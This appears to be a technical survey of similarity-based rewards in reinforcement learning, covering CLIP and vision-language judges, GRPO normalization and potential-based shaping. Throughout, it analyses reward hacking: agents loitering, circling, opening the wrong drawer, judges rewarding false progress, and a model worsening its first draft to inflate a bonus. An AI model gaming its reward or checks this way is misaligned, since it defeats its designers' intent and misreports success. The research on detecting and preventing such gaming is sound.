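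$$p = \frac{e^{f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau}}, \qquad r = \mathbb{1}[p > \beta]$$

f(o) is the embedding of the current image, g(l) is the embedding of the goal sentence, and the sum includes the goal itself. If p exceeds the threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so it cannot collect the same mistaken reward twice in one attempt.

The comparison cancels anything that raises an image's similarity to every goal equally, but it also discards how closely the image matches the goal in absolute terms. If τ is 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.28 and 0.27 to two alternatives gets a p of 0.84. An image with similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19 gets 0.99, although it matches the goal less well. The method therefore relies on the list including the wrong outcomes that the agent is likely to reach.

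Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android phone. Increasing the reward model's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both its accuracy and the agents' true performance in the house. The prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", presumably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely give commands. The reward stayed somewhat above true performance, but within the training budget the researchers never saw true performance fall while the reward rose.

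### Reversed, negated and unfinished behaviour

A single image is often enough to tell whether a robot is kneeling or an app is open, but many instructions also specify an order or a sequence of movements. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested whether similarity rewards reflect these requirements, using three game environments that rarely give rewards of their own. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent had to find food and build tools on the way to mining a diamond. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, it had to follow 97 written instructions that led past enemies and locked doors. In Minigrid, it had to touch objects in several rooms in a given order.

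The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from each game and then altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction. They played the behaviour backwards or negated the instruction, changing "do" to "do not". They also joined two pairs together and either swapped the order on one side or removed half of the behaviour, so that the agent did only one of the two things in the instruction. The behaviour did not fulfil the instruction in any of these altered pairs, but their similarity scores stayed high, even though the fine-tuning had used similar altered pairs as negative examples.

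*ViSTa Dataset* (Lindner, 2024) supports the result about order with more than 4,000 videos from virtual homes, Minecraft and the real world. CLIP, its video counterpart ViCLIP and GPT-4o all recognized objects well but failed to understand tasks with several steps. Only GPT-4o achieved non-trivial performance.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* then trained agents on two similarity rewards, one computed from the latest frame and the other from several recent frames. For comparison, it trained agents on the game's own reward alone and on that reward plus DEIR, which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and does not use the instructions. The score reflects how consistently an agent completes the subtasks.

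| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity, recent frames, plus exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three games, agents given similarity rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny. In that game, agents collected rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, the instructions were also part of the problem, because a fixed list does not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Yet the Crafter reward models had done very well on test pairs beforehand, where about 98% of the behaviour they accepted was correct.

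### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

The researchers wanted to separate the effect of wrong rewards from CLIP's other problems, so they read the agent's position in Montezuma's Revenge directly from the game and simulated rewards with faults they chose. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. All the agents in this table also received an exploration reward. The last column is the area under the reward curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

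| Simulated instruction reward | Reached the door | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little near each subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for subgoals in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

If an agent is rewarded for being near a subgoal, it can collect the reward while falling off the cliff beside it. When the reward did not depend on the order in which instructions were completed, agents kept pursuing the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. They would have earned more reward by completing every subgoal, but few ever discovered this.

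The experiment clearly shows the damage from false positives, but it is weaker evidence about false negatives. The researchers treat the agent with no instruction reward as the extreme case of false negatives. But exploration alone already solved this task, and even a perfect reward improved the area under the curve only slightly, so a missing reward could do little harm.

A second experiment compared the two types of error at the same rates, and false positives were again more harmful. However, the false-negative version removed a percentage of the subgoal rewards, while the false-positive version added a small one-off reward at the same percentage of all locations. A map has far more locations than subgoals, so the false-positive version probably contained many more errors.

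### The argument from over-optimistic values

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the difference. It treats the similarity reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the most reward the agent can still earn from state s. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, a state k steps away is worth $\gamma^k$. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent has skipped an instruction, so it appears to be 10 steps from the goal but is really 40 steps away. The estimate is then 0.60, while the true value is 0.13.

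Earlier work by Cheng and colleagues on reinforcement learning with such estimates bounds the resulting error, or bias:

$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\left(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\left(h(s_t)-\tilde{V}^*(s_t)\right)\right]\right)$$

The factor 1 − β, unrelated to DeepMind's threshold, sets how strongly h influences training, and Ṽ* is the best achievable value once h is part of the reward. Underestimates raise the first expectation, which averages over the states the best policy π* visits. This term is largest when h is zero everywhere, so missing rewards at worst remove the help h would have given. Overestimates raise the second expectation, which averages over the states the current policy π visits. This term grows if training draws the policy towards overrated states,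 and the paper finds no simple limit on it.

The argument assumes that the state an agent reaches shows whether it has followed an instruction, but a reward based on recent frames depends on how the agent got there. The researchers acknowledge this gap. The argument also assumes that an agent with an undeserved reward must go back and do what it skipped, but the researchers' own exploration agents bypassed a ladder and a conveyor belt in the instructions and reached the goal sooner. Finally, a larger upper bound allows for slower learning but does not prove that learning will be slower.

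The treatment of false negatives has a further weakness. The second expectation is guaranteed to be harmless only if h is pessimistic, which the paper defines as

$$\max_a \left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right]\right) \ge h(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. This is stricter than never overestimating. Suppose a state is worth 0.95 and the next one on the way to the goal is worth 1. If h is right about the first state but misses the second and gives it 0, the left side is 0 and the condition fails, even though h overestimates nothing. A missed reward straight after a correct one can therefore break the guarantee too. The argument explains well how false positives can feed on themselves, but it does not prove that false negatives are harmless.

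### BiMI: paying once and discounting frequent signals

The paper's remedy, called BiMI, pays for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity p(l|τ) between the instruction l and the recent behaviour τ reaches a threshold q̂. It then subtracts the share of steps on which the previous version of the policy reached that threshold:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat{q}] - p(l),\ 0\right)$$

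If "climb the ladder" passed on 5% of the previous policy's steps, the reward for passing again is 0.95. If it passed on 60% of them, the model is probably matching the instruction to unrelated behaviour, and the reward falls to 0.40.

The threshold comes from the scores of correct pairs and is meant to accept at least 90% of them. As printed, the procedure takes the 90th percentile of those scores, which would reject about 90% of correct pairs. The paper's own tests accepted about 95% or more, so the 10th percentile is probably the right one to use. Either way, the guarantee doesn't limit how often wrong behaviour passes.

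The results for the latest-frame reward were:

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI plus exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, and most of that gain came from the threshold. In Crafter, subtracting the frequency hurt performance, because the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly and BiMI treats repetition as a sign of error. BiMI alone never beat the exploration reward. Combining the two was clearly better than exploration alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about as good in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. An exploration-only agent is therefore a useful first baseline for checking whether the instructions add anything.

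### Asking a stronger model whether the task is done

CLIP is an old model, so an obvious alternative is to show the video to a modern vision-language model and ask whether the robot has finished. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which output 1 or 0 when given video frames and the instruction. In the paper's opening example, a simulated robot arm had to place a nut on a peg, and the model scored every step. The predicted reward rose throughout training while true success stayed at zero.

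Their measurements on demonstrations suggest why. For the nut task, the model accepted 5.3% of unfinished clips but only 0.6% of finished ones, so the robot had more to gain from nearly finishing than from finishing. Querying the model at every step made the problem worse than in the main experiments, where the model judged only the end of each episode. The policies in those experiments solved some tasks, though far less often than with true rewards.

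The repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. The researchers collect three to ten successful demonstrations and cut each into clips that end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second model sees the current instruction and some of its errors and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the new wording if it increases

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR}$$

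where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it accepts. The tiny second weight puts avoiding false positives far ahead of recognizing success. It also makes an instruction that rejects everything nearly optimal, so the researchers run the search ten times and keep the best result.

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
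|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

Even after the rewrite, the judge missed most successes in three of the four tasks. Training still improved in all the simulated tasks, with success rates up to 40% higher. On a real robot that put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-built success check. These results suggest that agents can tolerate many false negatives if the false positives disappear, and they are better evidence for this than the simulated Montezuma rewards. But these agents started with demonstrations, so they did not depend on the reward alone to find the goal.

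The zeros in the last column come from the demonstrations used in the search, which contain no failures by a learning policy. Some rewritten instructions leave obvious loopholes. One for closing a box accepts any final frame in which the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top, whether or not the box is closed. Policies trained with alternative wordings did about equally well, so the loophole did no visible harm in that experiment. Relying on wording is still risky. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can reverse such a model's assessment of the same behaviour.

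Gumbsch and colleagues tried a larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, on two tasks, and it did not produce better policies. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models from 2025 as the only source of reward for robots that started from random movements. The robots reached 50% success on seven of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. Most failures were cases of gaming, in which the judge rewarded progress that had not happened.

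SOLE-R1, the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter judge, reached the same mark on 24 tasks. They trained it on botched and reversed attempts as well as expert ones, and gaming increased substantially when they left out the non-expert attempts. SOLE-R1's remaining failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Training a judge on failed attempts thus seems to matter more than its general ability.

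### The wrong drawer

A rising success rate can hide gaming. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with rewards from Robometer, a reward model built for robot videos. They used the simulator to record how often the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer in 14.1%.

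| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another robot reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training. In separate runs, LIV, which scores the final frame by image–text similarity, increased wrong-object failures in some cases.

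Most early failures achieve nothing and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and Robometer scored it 0.61 on average, nearly as high as a success at 0.64 and far above the overall average of 0.32. Under a strong KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Training therefore replaced idle failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

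Luo and colleagues tried comparing the instruction with an alternative, as DeepMind's reward does, but this did not solve the problem. When they subtracted the score for an instruction naming the wrong drawer, the difference still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes, because Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but not which one. They fixed this by using the simulator to put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place after each attempt. They then rendered the images again and scored those with Robometer. The upper drawer now appeared untouched, and the average score for opening it fell to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The method needs no labels, but it requires training in a simulator that can move objects back.

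## Converting a similarity score into a reward: scaling, thresholds and shaping

To turn a similarity score into a reward, the designer has to decide how much a difference in score should count and when to reward it. Poor choices can lead to gaming even if the metric is reasonable, and these decisions cannot fix a metric that gives its highest scores to the wrong outputs.

### Small differences under GRPO

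Suppose a policy has become good at its task and four of its outputs score 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994. The order of these outputs may depend on something as minor as a comma. But because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an "illusory advantage" in image generation. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar pictures made from the same prompt. Normalization enlarges those small differences, and the policy learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. Random noise tends to average out over many groups, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for brighter colours, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

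*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value f plus noise with variance τ². If the two are independent, the noise makes up this share of the variance within a group:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 accounts for 0.04% of the variance when the standard deviation of the true values is 0.1, but 80% when it is 0.001. In the second case, the policy responds mostly to noise after normalization. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. Removing it made little difference with sparse, exact rewards.

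*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about the training update for a single prompt. For a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so a tenth of the variance means ten times the minimum error.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests three remedies: dropping prompts whose outputs score almost alike, using a reward model that distinguishes better between outputs, and changing the standard deviation term. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the example run from −0.0015 to 0.0015 for the tightly clustered group and from −0.3 to 0.3 for the other, so the clustered group has 1/200 of the other's influence. The designer then has to choose the reward's scale more carefully, because it affects the size of the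 updates and the balance with any KL penalty.

With the division in place, multiplying every score by a constant has almost no effect if similarity is the only reward. The factor of 2.5 in the usual CLIP score, for example, cancels out. Scaling still matters when the reward includes other terms, because it changes how much similarity counts relative to them.

### What a threshold gains and loses

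Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to translate and write headlines in Tibetan, did not use the cosine similarity s directly. They applied a threshold τ and rescaled what remained:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set τ to a minimal level of adequacy that the model had reached in its initial supervised training, so that reinforcement learning would refine usable outputs instead of amplifying noise from poor ones. The table shows the effect on one group of outputs, with an illustrative threshold of 0.55.

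| Similarity | Advantage without threshold | Reward with threshold | Advantage with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.07 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.53 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.53 | 0.33 | 1.63 |

The two weakest outputs now count the same, so the policy no longer learns to prefer one bad translation over another just because it shares a topic with the reference. But if all four outputs fall below the threshold, the policy learns nothing about meaning from that group. This is most likely on the hardest prompts, where feedback would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk with supervised training, after which the average similarity was already 0.56 for translation and 0.58 for headlines. A threshold set too high has the same drawback as the exact-match reward for code patches, which the model almost never earned.

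The rescaling also weakens the bonus for staying in one language relative to similarity. Similarity had a weight of 1.5 and the bonus was worth 1. With a threshold of 0.55, an output that mixes languages would need about 0.3 more cosine similarity to make up for the lost bonus, compared with 0.67 without rescaling.

The threshold does not reduce noise among good outputs. Above τ the reward is a linear function of the score, so GRPO's normalization cancels the scaling, and the scores from 0.991 to 0.994 produce the same advantages as before. A designer could add a cap, for instance by giving every score above 0.95 the same reward. Groups entirely above the cap would then stop influencing training, but any real improvement still possible there would go unrewarded. Groups with scores on both sides of the cap would still have the noise problem.

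A threshold also does not stop a policy from producing degenerate outputs that score well. The German hotel sentence scored so well on BLEURT that a threshold high enough to exclude it would exclude many good translations too.

### Loitering and cycling

For an agent that acts in many steps, the timing of the payments matters as much as their size. Suppose an agent receives its similarity score at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.95. It is one step from the goal, in a state with a similarity of 0.9. Finishing pays 1 and ends the episode. Staying where it is pays

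$$0.9 + 0.95 \cdot 0.9 + 0.95^2 \cdot 0.9 + \cdots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.95} = 18$$

so the agent does best by loitering next to the goal. Two steps of waiting already pay more than finishing. A reward of more than 18 for finishing would solve this case, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it would have to exceed 90.

Rewarding only increases in similarity stops an agent from collecting reward by standing still, but it can make the agent go in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in loops. An agent rewarded for increases in similarity could move from 0.9 back to 0.5 and return, collecting a reward of 0.4 each time. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*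 also went in circles, in a boat race it was supposed to finish.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives each state a potential Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

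The extra reward is the discounted new potential minus the old one. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of n steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel because the agent receives γΦ(s₁) for entering the second state and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it takes its next step. The final term, $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$, shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, and it is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

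In the loitering example, let the potential equal the similarity during the episode and zero once it ends. Each step of waiting now reduces the agent's reward by 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.045, for a discounted total of 0.9 if it waits forever. Finishing reduces the reward by 0.9 at once.

| Behaviour | Return with similarity paid at every step | Total from shaping | True reward | Return with shaping |
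|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 18 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Finish | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Only the true reward now separates the two. No cycle of states yields a net benefit either, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) notes. Moving from 0.9 to 0.5 loses 0.425 of reward, and moving back gains only 0.355, or 0.337 after discounting.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based shaping and multiplying the true reward by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal. Another shaping bonus may still be safe for a particular task.

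The shaping can speed up learning by giving the agent feedback before it reaches the goal. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *EvIL* that the ideal potential would be V*(s), the best return still achievable from state s. In an environment without randomness, every optimal action would then earn a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

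Similarity to a goal is a rough substitute for V*, and it helps to the extent that it rises along the path to the goal. A robot that must walk around a wall may first have to move away from the goal, and a potential based on visual similarity would discourage that early in training.

### The end of the episode and changing potentials

The proof requires a potential of zero at the end of every episode. Suppose a designer instead uses the similarity as the final potential. An agent can finish the task in 30 steps, or take one step into a lookalike state that ends the episode with a similarity of 0.9 but no true reward. The starting potential is the same for both options, so these totals leave it out. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lookalike state gives the agent 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86. Finishing earns 0.23 in discounted true reward and 0.21 from a final potential of 1, for a total of 0.44,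 so the agent would choose the lookalike state. With a final potential of zero, the lookalike state earns nothing and finishing still earns 0.23.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this correction to Grześ and points out a drawback. If the true reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, then under the correction every failed episode from the same starting point has the same return, however close it came to the goal. The returns therefore give the agent no lasting reason to explore near the goal. To avoid this, the paper keeps nonzero potentials at the end of an episode, which gives up the guarantee.

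The same cancellation limits the use of shaping with GRPO. If the algorithm gives each attempt one reward based on its total return, correct shaping adds the same constant to every attempt from the same start, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

The potential may also change during training, for example because the designer keeps improving the model that computes it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports that Devlin and Kudenko proved the optimal policies remain the same in that case. The terms cancel as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it entered. If a program scores a state with the old model on arrival and the new one on departure, the difference stays in the return.

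Shaping terms that cancel out do not guarantee stable learning. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods and considers it unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

### What the theorem does not repair

The theorem protects a true reward that already exists, such as a signal from a simulator when a drawer is open. Many designers use similarity precisely because they have no such signal. If they follow the theorem strictly, with similarity as the potential and zero at the end, every policy earns the same return and the agent has nothing to learn. If they keep the final similarity, the payments for progress add up, without discounting, to

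$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (S_t - S_{t-1}) = S_T - S_0$$

where $S_t$ is the similarity after step t. The best policy is then whichever one ends with the highest similarity, just as if the designer had paid once at the end. The agent has lost its incentive to loiter or circle, but it can still exploit the metric's errors. The robot that opened the wrong drawer would collect nearly full payment for it.

The starting point must also be outside the policy's control. The chart-drawing model that earned a bonus for improving its first draft increased the measured improvement by making that draft worse. If the first score had come from a blank page, a bad draft would not have increased the bonus.

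Even with a true reward, a misleading potential can waste training time. The 2011 paper on Q-values shows that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Experience can correct these estimates, but this takes time. If the potential is high at a dead end, the agent has to learn that the dead end is worthless before it moves on. Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, but a training run may end before the agent finds it.

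### Vision-language models as potentials

Müller and Kudenko tested the theorem with a potential that was often wrong. Their method, VLM-PBRS, shows a small vision-language model pairs of camera images and asks which is closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns to assign each image a number $r_\psi(s)$ that agrees with these preferences, and the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9 \cdot \sigma(r_\psi(s))$$

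or zero if the state ends the episode. The sigmoid σ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the true reward of 1, so that even an agent in the most promising state gains by finishing.

They compared this with RL-VLM-F, which learns from the same kind of preferences but uses the network's output directly as the reward. To make the comparison fair, they also gave both methods the true reward. The tasks involved a simulated robot arm, with five runs per method. The table also shows how often the vision-language model's preferences were right, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side.

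| Task | Correct preferences | Used as a potential | Paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than a hand-designed reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than the true reward alone | Similar to the potential |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than the true reward alone | Similar to the potential |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster than the true reward alone | Interfered with learning |
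| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster than the true reward alone | Interfered with learning |

The accuracy of the preferences did not predict where the direct reward would fail. It worked with 54.7% of preferences correct and failed with 70.2%, presumably because the kind of mistake mattered more than the number. On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the preferences were no better than chance, but the potential still helped slightly.

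To study bad preferences more closely, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each setting. Preferences that were usually wrong tended to slow early learning compared with using the true reward alone, as the theory allows. But even when every preference was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that any potential may make the agent explore more. If so, some of the improvement on the other tasks may not come from the vision-language model's knowledge.

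The results support potential-based shaping as a safer way to use an unreliable similarity score, if there is also a true reward. How much it speeds up learning varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned barely faster with it than with ordinary extra rewards. The main benefit was that results depended much less on how the designer scaled the extra terms.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language agents that do household and science tasks in text environments. A pretrained model acts as a judge and compares the agent's situation with a list of milestones, and the most advanced milestone reached sets the potential. On average across seven models, the judge picked the more advanced of two situations in 92.5% of cases and the right milestone in 74.7%. Adding the change in potential to the reward led to higher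 success rates than GRPO with a reward for only the final outcome, in every configuration tested.

Their method avoids complete cancellation on purpose. When it adds up future rewards, it discounts them by γρ instead of γ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The potential of the situation k steps ahead then stays in the return with the weight

$$w_k = \gamma(1-\rho)(\gamma\rho)^{k-1}$$

With γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the next situation has a weight of 0.475 and the one after it 0.226. Two failed attempts can now have different returns if one made more progress, which gives the policy something to learn from. But the theorem no longer applies, so a situation that is scored too highly can change which policy is best. The method also needs a successful expert attempt at each task to create its milestones.

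### Paying for progress within a drawing

Code that draws a picture also has intermediate states. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, rendered the unfinished program after every completed drawing command and scored each picture against the target image. The reward for a command is the change in score:

$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$$

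where $F_0$ is the score of an empty canvas, which the policy cannot alter. The changes add up to the final score minus $F_0$, so their plain sum favours the same final picture as an ordinary reward would. The benefit lies in how the method distributes credit. If a program draws a good sky and then a misplaced tree, an ordinary reward treats all its tokens alike, whereas the render-progress reward penalizes the tree.

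The method, IR4RL, also passes each change back to earlier tokens, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per token. A change 20 tokens later therefore counts for about 12%. Without this decay, results were worse, which suggests that the local credit matters. The final advantage of token t in program i is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

where the outcome term is GRPO's usual advantage for the finished picture and the process term is the weighted sum of changes. Kaduri and colleagues kept the outcome term because a program can improve the picture with every command and still stop far from the target. Raising the process weight α improved results up to about 10.

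They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on SVG drawings, using a form of pixel error as the score. The results on illustrations were:

| Training | Pixel error | LPIPS | DINO | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 22.26 | 85.48 | 11,300 |
| Outcome reward | 5.08 | 16.89 | 92.85 | 5,700 |
| Render progress | 2.27 | 12.28 | 95.89 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 9.79 | 97.48 | 2,500 |

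LPIPS and DINO similarity were not part of the reward, so their improvement suggests that the drawings really got better. People also preferred the full method's drawings to those from the outcome reward in 74.0% of comparisons. On scientific diagrams, with a different similarity score as the reward, the full method reached a DreamSim similarity of 86.9, compared with 83.9 for the outcome reward alone.

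These experiments show that a policy can learn much more from the same metric if it is rewarded for the specific commands that helped, but not that it is less able to game the metric. The same formula scores both the unfinished and finished drawings, so no separate true reward corrects the metric's errors. The method also depends on unfinished code being renderable and on later commands leaving earlier elements in place.

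### When normalization cancels a small weight

Designers often give a shaping term a small weight to limit the damage it can do. Under GRPO, that precaution can fail. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language agents on household tasks in a text environment and on a shopping site. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program compared the prediction with what happened. If $\Phi_t$ is the prediction's score, the extra reward was

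$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

These rewards added up to at most 0.1 per episode, while completing a household task gave a reward of 10. Yet all eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero.

The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. The true reward is then the same for all of them, so most of the remaining variation can come from the shaping term. If $s_i$ is attempt i's total change in prediction score, the normalized advantage is approximately

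$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and the weight λ disappears. Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 1% or less with each. The software also normalized individual steps instead of whole attempts, pooling up to 200 of them. The limit of 0.1 on an episode's total therefore offered no protection, because the normalization never used that total. Measured advantages reached 7 to 9 in size.

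Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly. Even without the division, adding the prediction reward never measurably improved success.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues did not strictly cover this reward, because the potential depended on the agent's predictions as well as the state. A potential computed from the state alone would meet the theorem's condition. But if the software normalizes individual steps in the same way, it would also magnify changes in that potential when every attempt in a group fails, however small a weight the designer chose.

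## Testing a similarity reward before training

A developer can find many of a metric's weaknesses before training. The test that takes the least work is to score outputs whose quality the developer already knows. Next, the developer can check how the metric ranks the policy's own samples. The last test is to use the metric to select the best of many samples and have people judge the selections. If a metric fails an early test, the developer can skip the later ones, which take more work.

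### Writing the probes

The developer samples perhaps 100 references and writes seven probes for each: a correct paraphrase and six bad outputs. The table shows the probes for the instruction "turn off the machine then clean it". Unigram F1 counts shared words, and bigram F1 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

| Probe | Output | Unigram F1 | Bigram F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | switch the machine off before cleaning | 0.46 | 0.18 |
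| One decisive error | turn on the machine then clean it | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Reordered | clean the machine then turn it off | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Keyword list | machine off clean | 0.60 | 0 |
| Truncated | turn off the machine | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Empty | (nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed string | follow the safety instructions | 0.18 | 0 |

Only the paraphrase is acceptable, yet four of the six bad outputs score higher on unigram F1. The reordered version tells someone to clean a running machine, and it gets a perfect score because it contains exactly the same words as the reference. Counting bigrams lowers its score to 0.33, since it shares only "the machine" and "machine then" with the reference. But the paraphrase shares only one bigram with the reference and drops to 0.18. Of the four bad outputs that scored higher than the paraphrase on unigrams, three still do on bigrams, and the keyword list now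 scores lower.

The result also depends on which paraphrase is used. "Turn the machine off then clean it" scores 1.00 on unigrams and 0.50 on bigrams, so the bigram score would pass the reordering test with this paraphrase. A near copy of the reference makes a metric look better than it is. The paraphrase should differ from the reference about as much as the policy's good outputs will.

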